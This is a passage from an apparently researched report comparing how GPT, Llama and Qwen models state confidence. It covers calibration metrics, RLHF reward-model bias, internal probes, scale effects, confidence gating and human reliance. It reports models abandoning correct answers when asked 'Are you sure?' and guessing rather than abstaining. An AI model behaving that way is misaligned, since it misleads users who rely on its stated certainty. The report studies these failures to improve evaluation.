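GPT-5.2 abandoned many more right answers when questioned than when contradicted. After "Are you sure?", it abandoned 72 of its 133 right answers and corrected 6 wrong ones. After "You are wrong!", it abandoned 30 and corrected 11. Claude showed the opposite pattern, abandoning 9 right answers when asked if it was sure and 93 when told it was wrong. Llama 4 Scout abandoned few right answers in either case (6 and 14), but it had only 73 to begin with.

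Saadat and Nemzer suggest that the two challenges trigger different conversational habits the models learned in training. They did not include a neutral follow-up, such as asking for the answer again, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between replies. But such variation wouldn't explain why GPT-5.2 changed more than twice as many right answers after one challenge as after the other.

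The confidence score is hard to interpret because it isn't a proper scoring rule. A model that is more likely right than wrong always maximizes its expected score by stating 100. If its chance of being right is 70%, its expected score is 28 points for honestly stating 70 and 40 points for stating 100. Gemini had the highest score, but it would have scored almost exactly the same by stating 100 every time.

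Llama's score of −8.9 doesn't necessarily mean it was systematically overconfident, though Saadat and Nemzer take the negative score as a sign that it was. Llama was right 36.5% of the time, so if it had stated 33% confidence for every answer, it would have been slightly underconfident and still scored −8.9. The scores therefore can't be used to determine whether Llama or GPT-5.2 had the larger overconfidence gap.

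They do show something about how well each model separated right answers from wrong ones. Let $c^{+}$ be GPT-5.2's mean confidence when it was right and $c^{-}$ its mean confidence when it was wrong. Its total of 8,543 points means that

$$133\,c^{+} - 67\,c^{-} = 8543$$

GPT-5.2's average confidence on right answers, $c^{+}$, can't exceed 100, so its average on wrong answers, $c^{-}$, was at most 71. It was therefore at least 29 points less confident when it was wrong, and its overall average was at most 90%. For Llama 4 Scout, the same calculation gives a difference of at most 28.5 points, which would require stating 100 for every right answer. So GPT-5.2's confidence distinguished right from wrong answers better than Llama 4 Scout's did, probably by a wide margin.

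This makes GPT-5.2's reaction to "Are you sure?" more surprising. The equation also implies that its mean confidence in its right answers was at least 65%, yet it changed more than half of them. In Pawitan and Holmes's study, GPT-4 Turbo similarly stated 100% confidence in its answers to logic questions, then changed most of them when asked to think again.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a different kind of test that includes GPT-6 models, measures how often a model guesses when it could decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, wrote its 6,000 difficult questions with the help of an AI agent, on subjects including law, health and software. The model has no search tools, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

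Another language model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If there are $i$ incorrect replies, $p$ partially correct ones and $a$ abstentions, the guess rate is

$$\text{guess rate} = \frac{i}{i + p + a}$$

Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of a model's responses, excluding correct ones, that are wrong answers rather than abstentions or partial answers.

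Guessing is related to overconfidence because a model that overestimates its chances of being right will abstain too rarely. But the test doesn't require models to state their confidence, and a model can guess often while being perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 10% chance on each of 50 others. If it answers only the first 50, it will get about 30 right and 20 wrong. Its guess rate will be 29%, because it answered 20 of the 70 questions it didn't get right. If it answers all 100, its guess rate will be 100%. In both cases, the model would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 60% confidence on the first 50 questions and 10% on the others.

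The table shows guess rates for OpenAI's models and two Qwen models. Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October 2026.

| Model | Questions | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | Original | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 51% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Original | 23% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Original | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Revised | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Revised | 55% |

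Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra guessed far less than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones, so the GPT-6.2 figures in its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) don't show that OpenAI's models have started guessing more again.

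The two Qwen models guessed less than the OpenAI models tested on the original questions. The Decoder reported guess rates of 23% for Qwen3.7-Max and 40% for Qwen3.8-Max, with accuracy of about 31% for both. Alibaba has since released a newer flagship, Qwen4-Max.

Jackson and colleagues placed the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 among the models with relatively low accuracy but a low guess rate. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had a high guess rate, so frequent guessing was not limited to OpenAI's closed models. But Jackson and colleagues also counted GPT-5.1 among the more reliable models, and GPT-6 Astra's guess rate was 41 points below its predecessor's. That drop is much larger than the 11-point difference between GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-Max, which makes it hard to treat guessing as a fixed trait of either family.

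A model can also get a low guess rate by answering few questions. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Qwen3.7-Max achieved its 23% guess rate partly by declining more than half the questions. Since its accuracy was 31%, it would have been wrong on about 16% of all questions, compared with 28% for Qwen3.8-Max and 49% for GPT-5, which got 39% right.

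## Why models state more certainty than their accuracy supports

Models may be overconfident because of how developers train them, because the chat format presents an answer as the model's own, or because a model's internal assessment of an answer doesn't carry over into the number it states. The wording of the question and the scale it uses also matter. Any of these could affect nearly all models, but it would make one family more overconfident than another only if it affected GPT, Llama and Qwen models to different degrees.

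### Training on human preferences

A common part of instruction tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It could raise stated confidence like this:

1. People compare two replies to a prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of reply people chose.
3. The chat model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.
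4. If confident replies get higher scores, the chat model learns to sound confident even when it is wrong.

For a prompt $x$ with chosen reply $y_c$ and rejected reply $y_r$, the training in step 2 minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The formula rewards agreement with people's choices, whether or not the reply they chose was true.

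In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour confidence. They took pairs of replies that people had compared and attached random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same reply differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even if people had rejected that reply.

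The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B in several ways. The table shows results on TruthfulQA and on professional subjects from MMLU when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. "Ceiling" is accuracy plus ECE, which is the highest the model's mean confidence could have been.

| Training | TruthfulQA: accuracy | ECE | Ceiling | MMLU: accuracy | ECE | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
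| Before RLHF | 41% | 0.461 | 87% | 48% | 0.431 | 91% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 47% | 0.425 | 89% | 50% | 0.408 | 91% |
| RLHF with requests for confidence | 44% | 0.548 | 99% | 50% | 0.495 | 100% |
| RLHF with corrected rewards | 45% | 0.349 | 79% | 48% | 0.332 | 81% |

Ordinary RLHF made little difference to Llama. The ceiling on its confidence rose by less than two points on all six question sets, and ECE fell on four of them because accuracy rose by more than the ceiling did. Leng and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary RLHF worsens calibration fits their Mistral 7B results better, although the increases in ECE were small there too. Llama's confidence was already high before RLHF, so something earlier in its training must have contributed.

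The prompts in ordinary RLHF included no requests for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias towards high scores had little chance to take effect. When Leng and colleagues added such requests to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model, Llama's confidence scores were almost always at the maximum. On GSM8K and a counting task, its accuracy and ECE added up to exactly 1 and its AUROC was 0.5, which is what a score of 10 out of 10 on every answer would produce.

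The corrected version removed the confidence score from each reply before calculating the reward, then adjusted the reward according to that score:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the reply without its score, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If a reply is one point better than average, stating full confidence adds a point to the reward and stating no confidence subtracts one. If the reply is worse than average, the effect reverses.

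The same starting model ended up with a ceiling of 79% to 99% on TruthfulQA, depending on the prompts and rewards. This 20-point range is larger than most of the differences between GPT, Llama and Qwen models of similar accuracy, so training could easily make the families differ.

Newer reward models still have the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five scored blunt wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer also made them less likely to score it above a wrong one, reducing their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. One developer had made three of the five by applying the same training process to one Llama model and two Qwen models. All three showed the bias, so a developer wouldn't avoid it just by choosing one family over the other.

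Developers also train models on problems with answers that software can check, such as maths problems. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 3B became most overconfident when the reward depended only on getting the answer right. Under that reward, high confidence in a wrong answer carries no extra penalty. Rewards based on the Brier score, which penalise unjustified confidence, left the model well calibrated. Qwen 3 4B and Google's Gemma 4 showed similar trends.

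None of these experiments shows that OpenAI's training made GPT models more confident than Llama or Qwen models. Outside researchers would need OpenAI's reward models, or GPT checkpoints from before and after RLHF, to test that directly.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

The chat format uses special markers to separate the user's turns from the model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on whose turn the answer appears in. The format had a small effect on the calibration of token probabilities compared with instruction tuning, but a large effect on stated confidence.

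The researchers took MMLU questions and presented the four options one at a time as the answer. In one version, the answer appeared in the model's turn, as if the model had given it. In the other, the user supplied both the question and the answer. The researchers then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

The paper tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, using three measures of confidence. When models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", their confidence was on average 27 percentage points higher for their "own" answers. When they gave a percentage, it was 18 points higher. The paper's headline figure of 26% is close to the average for the phrases. It isn't the maximum for a single model, since Qwen3 30B's confidence was 46 points higher on that measure.

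The table shows how many points higher confidence was for the model's "own" answers when it gave a percentage.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU without options | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 29.6 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.5 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 35.4 | 25.6 | 0.7 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

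The bias towards a model's own answers was stronger in Qwen on MMLU and stronger in Llama on GSM8K, so it doesn't look like a fixed trait of either family. GPT-5.2 fell between the two Llama models and the two Qwen models on MMLU. This is the only result here for a GPT model, and it doesn't suggest that GPT is unusually biased.

The bias could still distort comparisons between models. On MMLU, moving the answer from the user's turn to the model's turn raised ECE by 0.347 for Qwen3 30B and by only 0.020 for Llama 3.1 70B. A study could therefore find Qwen much worse calibrated than Llama if it asked the models about their own answers, but might find little difference if it presented the same answers as the user's.

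The researchers presented answers as the models' own, but the models had not necessarily produced them, and three of every four of these answers were wrong. The wording also differed slightly between the versions. With the percentage scale, one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the turn may not explain the whole effect.

Authorship may not be the only reason a model favours an answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open-weight models answers without saying who had written them. On questions they had got wrong, the models stated 4.4 points more confidence in their own answer than in another model's wrong answer. A model might do this just because it finds its own answer more plausible.

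Even when the answers came from the user, the confidence scores for the four options added up to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on how the researchers asked. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own. Removing the bias towards a model's own answers would therefore reduce overconfidence but not eliminate it.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text, to test whether it has a better estimate of its accuracy than the one it states. This requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't do it with closed GPT models. They could do it with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, but none of the three studies below included them.

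In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They had each model answer each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to find a direction in the activations along which this success rate increases. They fitted a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances of being right without answering.

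Both probes worked. In Qwen, the first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. But the two probes relied on almost unrelated directions. Researchers measure the similarity of two directions $u$ and $v$ with the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

In Qwen, the cosine between the two directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Miao and Ungar concluded that the model had information about its accuracy but did not use it when stating its confidence.

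That conclusion is plausible, but right angles alone don't prove it. For activations $h$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the signals along the two directions have covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}(u \cdot h,\; v \cdot h) = u^{\top}\Sigma\, v$$

This can be large even when $u$ and $v$ are at right angles, because different parts of the activations often rise and fall together. To check that the result wasn't specific to one pair of directions, Miao and Ungar compared sets of ten directions for each signal and found them about as far apart as random sets.

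They also showed that the confidence direction affects the confidence the model states. Adding part of it to the activations, a technique called steering, raised Llama's average confidence on maths problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. When they used the first probe to choose how much to steer on each question, ECE on these problems fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

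Asking for an answer and a confidence in the same prompt changed the directions for high confidence and high accuracy from slightly similar (cosine up to 0.26) to opposed (cosine as low as −0.63). Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the reasoning can't be the cause. The request to do both tasks may be the cause instead.

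The results hint that instruction tuning removes a difference between the families. Before tuning, Qwen's stated confidence was 15 to 20 points higher than Llama's, but afterward both averaged about 88%. The size of the earlier difference is uncertain because Llama's confidence on MMLU without steering was 49% in one set of results and 19% in another.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the particular parts of a model that inflate its confidence. They used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, and their method had four steps:

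1. The model answers a factual question, then states its confidence from 0 to 99.
2. When the answer is wrong, the researchers replace it with the right one and ask for the confidence again, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.
3. They select the cases in which the model was confident in its wrong answer and became much less confident once it saw the right one.
4. They trace which components account for the difference, then switch those components off or adjust them to see whether confidence falls.

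Removing fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' internal preference for high numbers over low ones. In Qwen, the components involved were mostly blocks in the last third of the network that process each position in the text separately. In Llama, they also included two attention heads, which move information from one position to another.

Adjusting the ten most important components cut ECE on a set of trivia questions from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The improvements on MMLU were smaller. An adjustment can also lower ECE while making the scores less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. This probably happened with Llama, where the adjustment that reached an ECE of 0.020 had a worse Brier score (0.161) than a milder one with an ECE of 0.063 (0.146).

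Different components can produce the same level of confidence, and both models were badly overconfident to begin with. Zhao and colleagues suggest that later stages of training may increase this overconfidence, but they didn't compare the models before and after those stages.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* found that models automatically assess an answer as they produce it. It also tested whether models retrieve that assessment when asked for their confidence or work out a new number. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and focused on the line break right after the answer, where the model can't yet have used the request for a confidence score.

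In one experiment, they copied the activations at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. In another, they blocked the model from attending to the question and answer when it was about to write its score. This changed the score about 10% of the time, no more often than a control condition did. Blocking attention to the line break changed the score about 21% of the time. The model seems to have stored an assessment at the line break and retrieved it later.

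Activations after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for a set of measures based on token probability. Several experiments gave similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B, but the study included no Llama model.

This looks hard to reconcile with Miao and Ungar's finding that stated confidence and accuracy are almost unrelated inside the model. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Miao and Ungar asked for confidence before the model had produced an answer to assess. The stored assessment was also far from perfect, since Gemma's confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

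### Round numbers and the choice of scale

When models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, they mostly use only a few of the 101 possible scores. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models the same prompt on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The three most common scores made up 78% to 92% of the scores each model gave.

They also tried shorter scales, and measured how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Let $H$ be the share of right answers with confidence above a cut-off and $F$ the share of wrong answers above it. The measure, called meta-d′, is

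$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones are above the cut-off, meta-d′ is 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.36. If the shares are equal, it is zero. Dai and Wang divided this by a measure of how well the model did the task itself, to get what they call efficiency. An efficiency of 1 means that the confidence scores capture all the available information.

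| Model | Most common score | Share of scores | Three most common | Efficiency, 0 to 100 | Efficiency, 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 0.62 | 0.68 |

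All six models did better with a scale from 0 to 20 than with one from 0 to 100. The shorter scale also reduced GPT-5.2's lead over Llama 4 Maverick from 0.10 to 0.06, so about two-fifths of that lead depended on the choice of scale. Scales from 0 to 5 did worse, probably because they had too few values to express differences.

The models adapted poorly to unusual scales. On a scale where 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, they still gave scores near the top. A score of 95 there equals 87.5 on the ordinary scale, because it is 35 points into a 40-point range. On a scale from 3 to 38, GPT-5.2 gave a score well outside the range 9% of the time, Maverick 13% and Qwen3 30B 21%. Even on a scale from 0 to 73, at least three-quarters of GPT-5.2's and Qwen's scores were multiples of five.

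Dai and Wang suggest that models give these numbers more often than others because they are so common in training text. That would affect every model family, but developers use different data and training methods, so the most frequent number could differ between families.

The accuracy figures in this study may be unreliable. GPT-5.2 got only 78% of the GSM8K problems right and Qwen3 235B got 75%, while *On Calibration of Large Language Models* reports 94% for the much smaller Qwen3 8B. Errors in marking or extracting the answers might explain this. They would affect the efficiency and ECE figures, but not the counts of how often each model gave each confidence score.

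### How one prompt can create a family difference

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of questions correctly. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, one always gives 95 and the other always gives 90. A study that counts ratings of 95 or above as extreme confidence would put all of the first model's answers in that category and none of the second's. It would also find the first model overconfident by 5 points and the second perfectly calibrated. On a scale from 0 to 10, both models might give 9, which would hide the difference between them.

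Something similar could happen with the models that Dai and Wang tested. A cut-off of 95 includes GPT-5.2's most common score but not Llama 4's, which would make GPT look more extreme. A cut-off of 100 excludes both of those scores but includes Qwen3 30B's most common score. Neither cut-off is wrong, but they would support different claims about which family is most extreme.

ECE has the same problem when so many scores share a few values. With ten bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU was 0.082 and Maverick's was 0.115. With ten bins containing equal numbers of answers, the figures were 0.051 and 0.078. GPT-5.2 had the lower ECE both times, but changing the bins lowered each model's ECE by about as much as the difference between the models.

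Researchers who send the same question to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 may unintentionally give them different text. Kim and Kang note that the standard chat format for Qwen2.5 adds an instruction telling the model that it is Qwen, a helpful assistant, while the format for Llama 3 adds none.

The form of an answer can also affect stated confidence. When Kim and Kang supplied correct TriviaQA answers, the models' stated confidence was 11.4 points higher for the dataset's main version of an answer than for the first alternative on its list. Across their four datasets, it was only 5.6 points higher for the main version than for a plausible wrong answer. One model family might therefore state higher confidence than another simply because it writes its answers in a more standard form.

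The marking rule also affects the overconfidence gap, because it changes measured accuracy. Requiring an exact match with the accepted answer, instead of allowing one to contain the other, lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 points on three of the datasets and widened the gaps by the same amount. Exact matching would lower accuracy more for a model family that tends to give longer answers.

Kim and Kang's main experiment examined comparisons between stated confidence and token probability. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they calculated its token probability. That text was either the question alone or the full prompt the model had originally answered, including the request for a confidence score.

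The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt. After a bare question, a chat model might be more likely to begin with a full sentence than with the answer alone, which would explain the lower probability. Token probability also ranked answers better after the full prompt, with its average AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757, while the AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.702.

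In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed which of the two measures had the lower ECE. A study could therefore conclude that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities in one family and worse in another because of where it measured the token probabilities. Kim and Kang tested only open-weight models, so their results don't show how large the effect would be for GPT.

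Some differences between model families persist when the question changes. In Dai and Wang's study, the six models ranked in the same order of efficiency on all five scales that started at 0 and ended at 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. GPT-5.2 ranked first each time, so its scores seem to have separated right answers from wrong ones better than the Llama and Qwen models' scores did on each of these scales. But Dai and Wang tried other wordings only on GPT-5.2, so a different prompt might have changed the order.

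## Using stated confidence in evaluation and deployment

Companies can accept answers whose stated confidence reaches a threshold and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. This works only if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than correct ones.

### A threshold of 90

Suppose a system accepts any answer with a confidence of 90 or more. A saturated model answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% right. It gives 970 answers a score of 95 or more and the other 30 a score below 90. If the scores carry no information, the accepted answers are right as often as the rest:

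$$970 \times 0.8 = 776 \text{ right}, \qquad 970 \times 0.2 = 194 \text{ wrong}$$

The gate blocks 6 of the 200 wrong answers, along with 24 correct ones. Even if all 30 blocked answers were among the 200 wrong ones, 17.5% of the accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 20% without a gate.

The same threshold can have different effects on other models. Suppose a second model is also right on 80% of 1,000 answers, but gives a confidence score of 95 for 600 of them, of which 570 are right, and 70 for the other 400. Suppose a third model gives a score of 85 for every answer and is right 90% of the time.

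| Model | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 80% | 970 | 20% |
| Informative | 80% | 600 | 5% |
| Always 85 | 90% | 0 | none accepted |

The system rejects every answer from the most accurate model and accepts nearly every answer from the saturated one.

Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't solve the problem, because the answers stay in the same order. If the saturated model's mean confidence is 96, subtracting 16 points brings the mean down to 80 and the overconfidence gap to zero. But a threshold of 90 then rejects every answer, and a threshold of 74 accepts the same 970 answers that a threshold of 90 accepted before.

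Shen proved that this holds for any correction $g$ that always turns a higher score into a higher score:

$$\{i : g(c_i) \ge g(t)\} = \{i : c_i \ge t\}$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $t$ is a threshold. Any group of answers that a threshold can select after the correction, a threshold could also select before it. The correction therefore can't change the AUROC or the error rate at a given number of accepted answers.

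For the small models that Cacioli tested, the ranking depended largely on the 3% to 13% of scores below the ceiling. One simple way to check such scores is to test whether the answers above the threshold are more accurate than the full set. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) treats this as the most direct test of whether confidence is informative.

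### Automated grading

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested how well confidence could identify grades that need a human check. Seven open-weight models from the gpt-oss, Llama and Qwen families judged whether students' answers in chemistry, general science and electronics met particular marking criteria.

Stated confidence had the lowest average ECE of the three methods tried, at 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement among five sampled grades and 0.235 for token probability. Agreement did badly because all five grades matched 89.5% of the time, but the models were right only about 74% of the time. Among the larger models, however, token probability was better at ranking than stated confidence on two of the three sets of answers, as measured by average AUROC.

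The table shows the larger models' results for stated confidence, averaged over the three sets.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.1% | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 80B, reasoning version | 75.3% | 0.167 | 0.206 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 80B, standard version | 75.0% | 0.152 | 0.214 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 0.151 | 0.206 | 0.58 |

All four models were about equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain much of OpenAI's advantage in ECE. The result agrees with the earlier comparison of gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3 8B, though OpenAI's closed models may behave differently.

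Even so, a strict gate would automate little of the work. If at most 5% of the accepted grades could be wrong, gpt-oss-120b could handle 11.5% of the general science grades. Llama 3.3 70B could handle 19.5%, the most of any model, despite its higher ECE and lower AUROC. Those two measures cover all the answers, so they can miss how accurate the few highest-scoring ones are, which is what a strict gate depends on.

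### What a fair comparison should report

In a simulation by Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, giving every answer the same score, equal to overall accuracy, produced a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.5. Scores based only on the difficulty of each question did well on both measures, with an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although they ignored what the answer said. A comparison of GPT, Llama and Qwen therefore needs several measures:

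- Accuracy on the same questions, preferably with models of similar accuracy.
- The full distribution of scores, including the share at exactly the maximum, rather than a count above a single cut-off.
- The overconfidence gap, with its sign.
- The Brier score, alongside the best score the model could have got by stating one number every time.
- AUROC, with the rule for ties.
- The exact prompt, including the scale and any worked examples, and results for more than one wording.
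- The number of missing scores for each model and how the researchers treated them.

The prompt can greatly change a model's stated confidence in a single answer. Xia and colleagues asked for confidence in seven ways, using different scales, key words and verbal categories, and the score for one GPT-4o answer about a children's television series ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Across nine models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and three Qwen models, stated confidence varied more with the prompt than four other confidence measures did. But the comparison put stated confidence at a disadvantage, because the researchers changed its scale and wording, while for the other measures they changed only the instruction to answer the question.

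Missing scores can affect one model far more than another. In Shen's study, ten of the eleven models gave a usable confidence score more than 99% of the time, but Llama 3.2 1B did so only 71.6% of the time. Shen's proposed gate sends a person any reply that lacks a readable answer or score. This rule is sensible for deployment, but it would make a model that often fails to follow the format look more cautious than it is.

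### How people respond to confident wording

Most users see a model's confidence in words rather than scores. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how often confidently worded answers were wrong and how often people relied on such wording. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 MMLU questions in each of five languages. The prompt contained ten worked examples, half expressing certainty and half doubt.

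The researchers then classified the models' wording as weak ("I think"), moderate or strong ("I am 100% sure"). Across the five languages, strongly worded answers were wrong 15% of the time for GPT-4o, 39% for Llama 70B and 49% for Llama 8B.

Rathi and colleagues call this the overconfidence rate, but it depends heavily on the model's accuracy. A model that worded every answer strongly would have an overconfidence rate equal to its overall error rate. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the error rate for strongly worded answers and the second is the model's overall error rate. The last column shows how often people relied on strong wording.

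| Language | GPT-4o | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | People relied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% / 19% | 36% / 33% | 38% / 41% | 66% |
| French | 16% / 24% | 43% / 42% | 63% / 63% | 55% |
| German | 15% / 22% | 66% / 66% | 77% / 77% | 62% |
| Japanese | 15% / 23% | 53% / 54% | 70% / 69% | 79% |

For the Llama models, strong wording was almost unrelated to whether an answer was right. GPT-4o's wording was somewhat informative, since its strongly worded answers were wrong 7 to 8 percentage points less often than its answers overall. Its lower error rate on strongly worded answers therefore came from both higher overall accuracy and better use of strong wording.

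The rate also doesn't show how often a model makes confident errors. GPT-4o used strong wording in 42% of its English answers and 80% of its Mandarin ones. In Mandarin, 18% of the strongly worded answers were wrong. Strongly worded errors therefore made up about 14% of all its Mandarin answers, compared with about 5% in English.

The researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and tested them in that language and in English. The participants saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on replies with strong wording 65% of the time on average.

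Rathi and colleagues multiplied this reliance by the error rate to estimate how often people would accept a strongly worded wrong answer. The estimates for English were 7% for GPT-4o, 24% for Llama 70B and 25% for Llama 8B. They are rough because they combine reliance measured on geography questions with error rates from MMLU. In practice, people would also see the answer and might recognise some mistakes.

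Removing expressions of certainty wouldn't necessarily help, because people relied on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. The effect of hedging also varies by language. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, but participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English.

### Recalibrating the scores

Some changes to the prompt reduced calibration error in earlier tests, including asking for confidence without an answer, using a scale from 0 to 20, and presenting the answer as the user's. Recalibration instead leaves the prompt alone and corrects the scores afterwards. It takes three steps:

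1. Collect the model's scores on questions with known answers.
2. Fit a function that turns each score into an estimated chance of being right.
3. Apply that function to new answers to similar questions.

A common method, Platt scaling, uses this function:

$$\hat c = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, $\hat c$ is the corrected one, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to the known answers. Temperature scaling is a simpler version with $b = 0$ and a positive $a$. It can't move a score from above 50% to below 50%, so it can't fix a model that always states more than 50% confidence but is usually wrong.

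The table shows ECEs from Zhao and colleagues for the first two rows and from Shen for the last two.

| Model and questions | Before | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 |

Recalibration may not need many questions with known answers. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found large improvements with 50 maths examples, although it corrected token probabilities rather than stated confidence.

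The main objection is that better calibration doesn't make errors easier to find. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to the stated confidence of a mix of models, which cut ECE from 0.299 to 0.034 but left AUROC at 0.610. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that Platt scaling and a similar method often cut calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03, but tended to squeeze the scores into a narrow range near the average. In the worked example, recalibration would give nearly all the saturated model's answers a confidence of about 80%. That figure would be accurate overall, but a person would still have to check all the answers to find the 200 errors.

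A correction or threshold may also fail on questions unlike those used to set it. Shen used ARC's school science questions to choose thresholds that kept errors among accepted answers to 20%, then applied those thresholds to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, and Llama 3.1 8B's error rate was nearly 50%.

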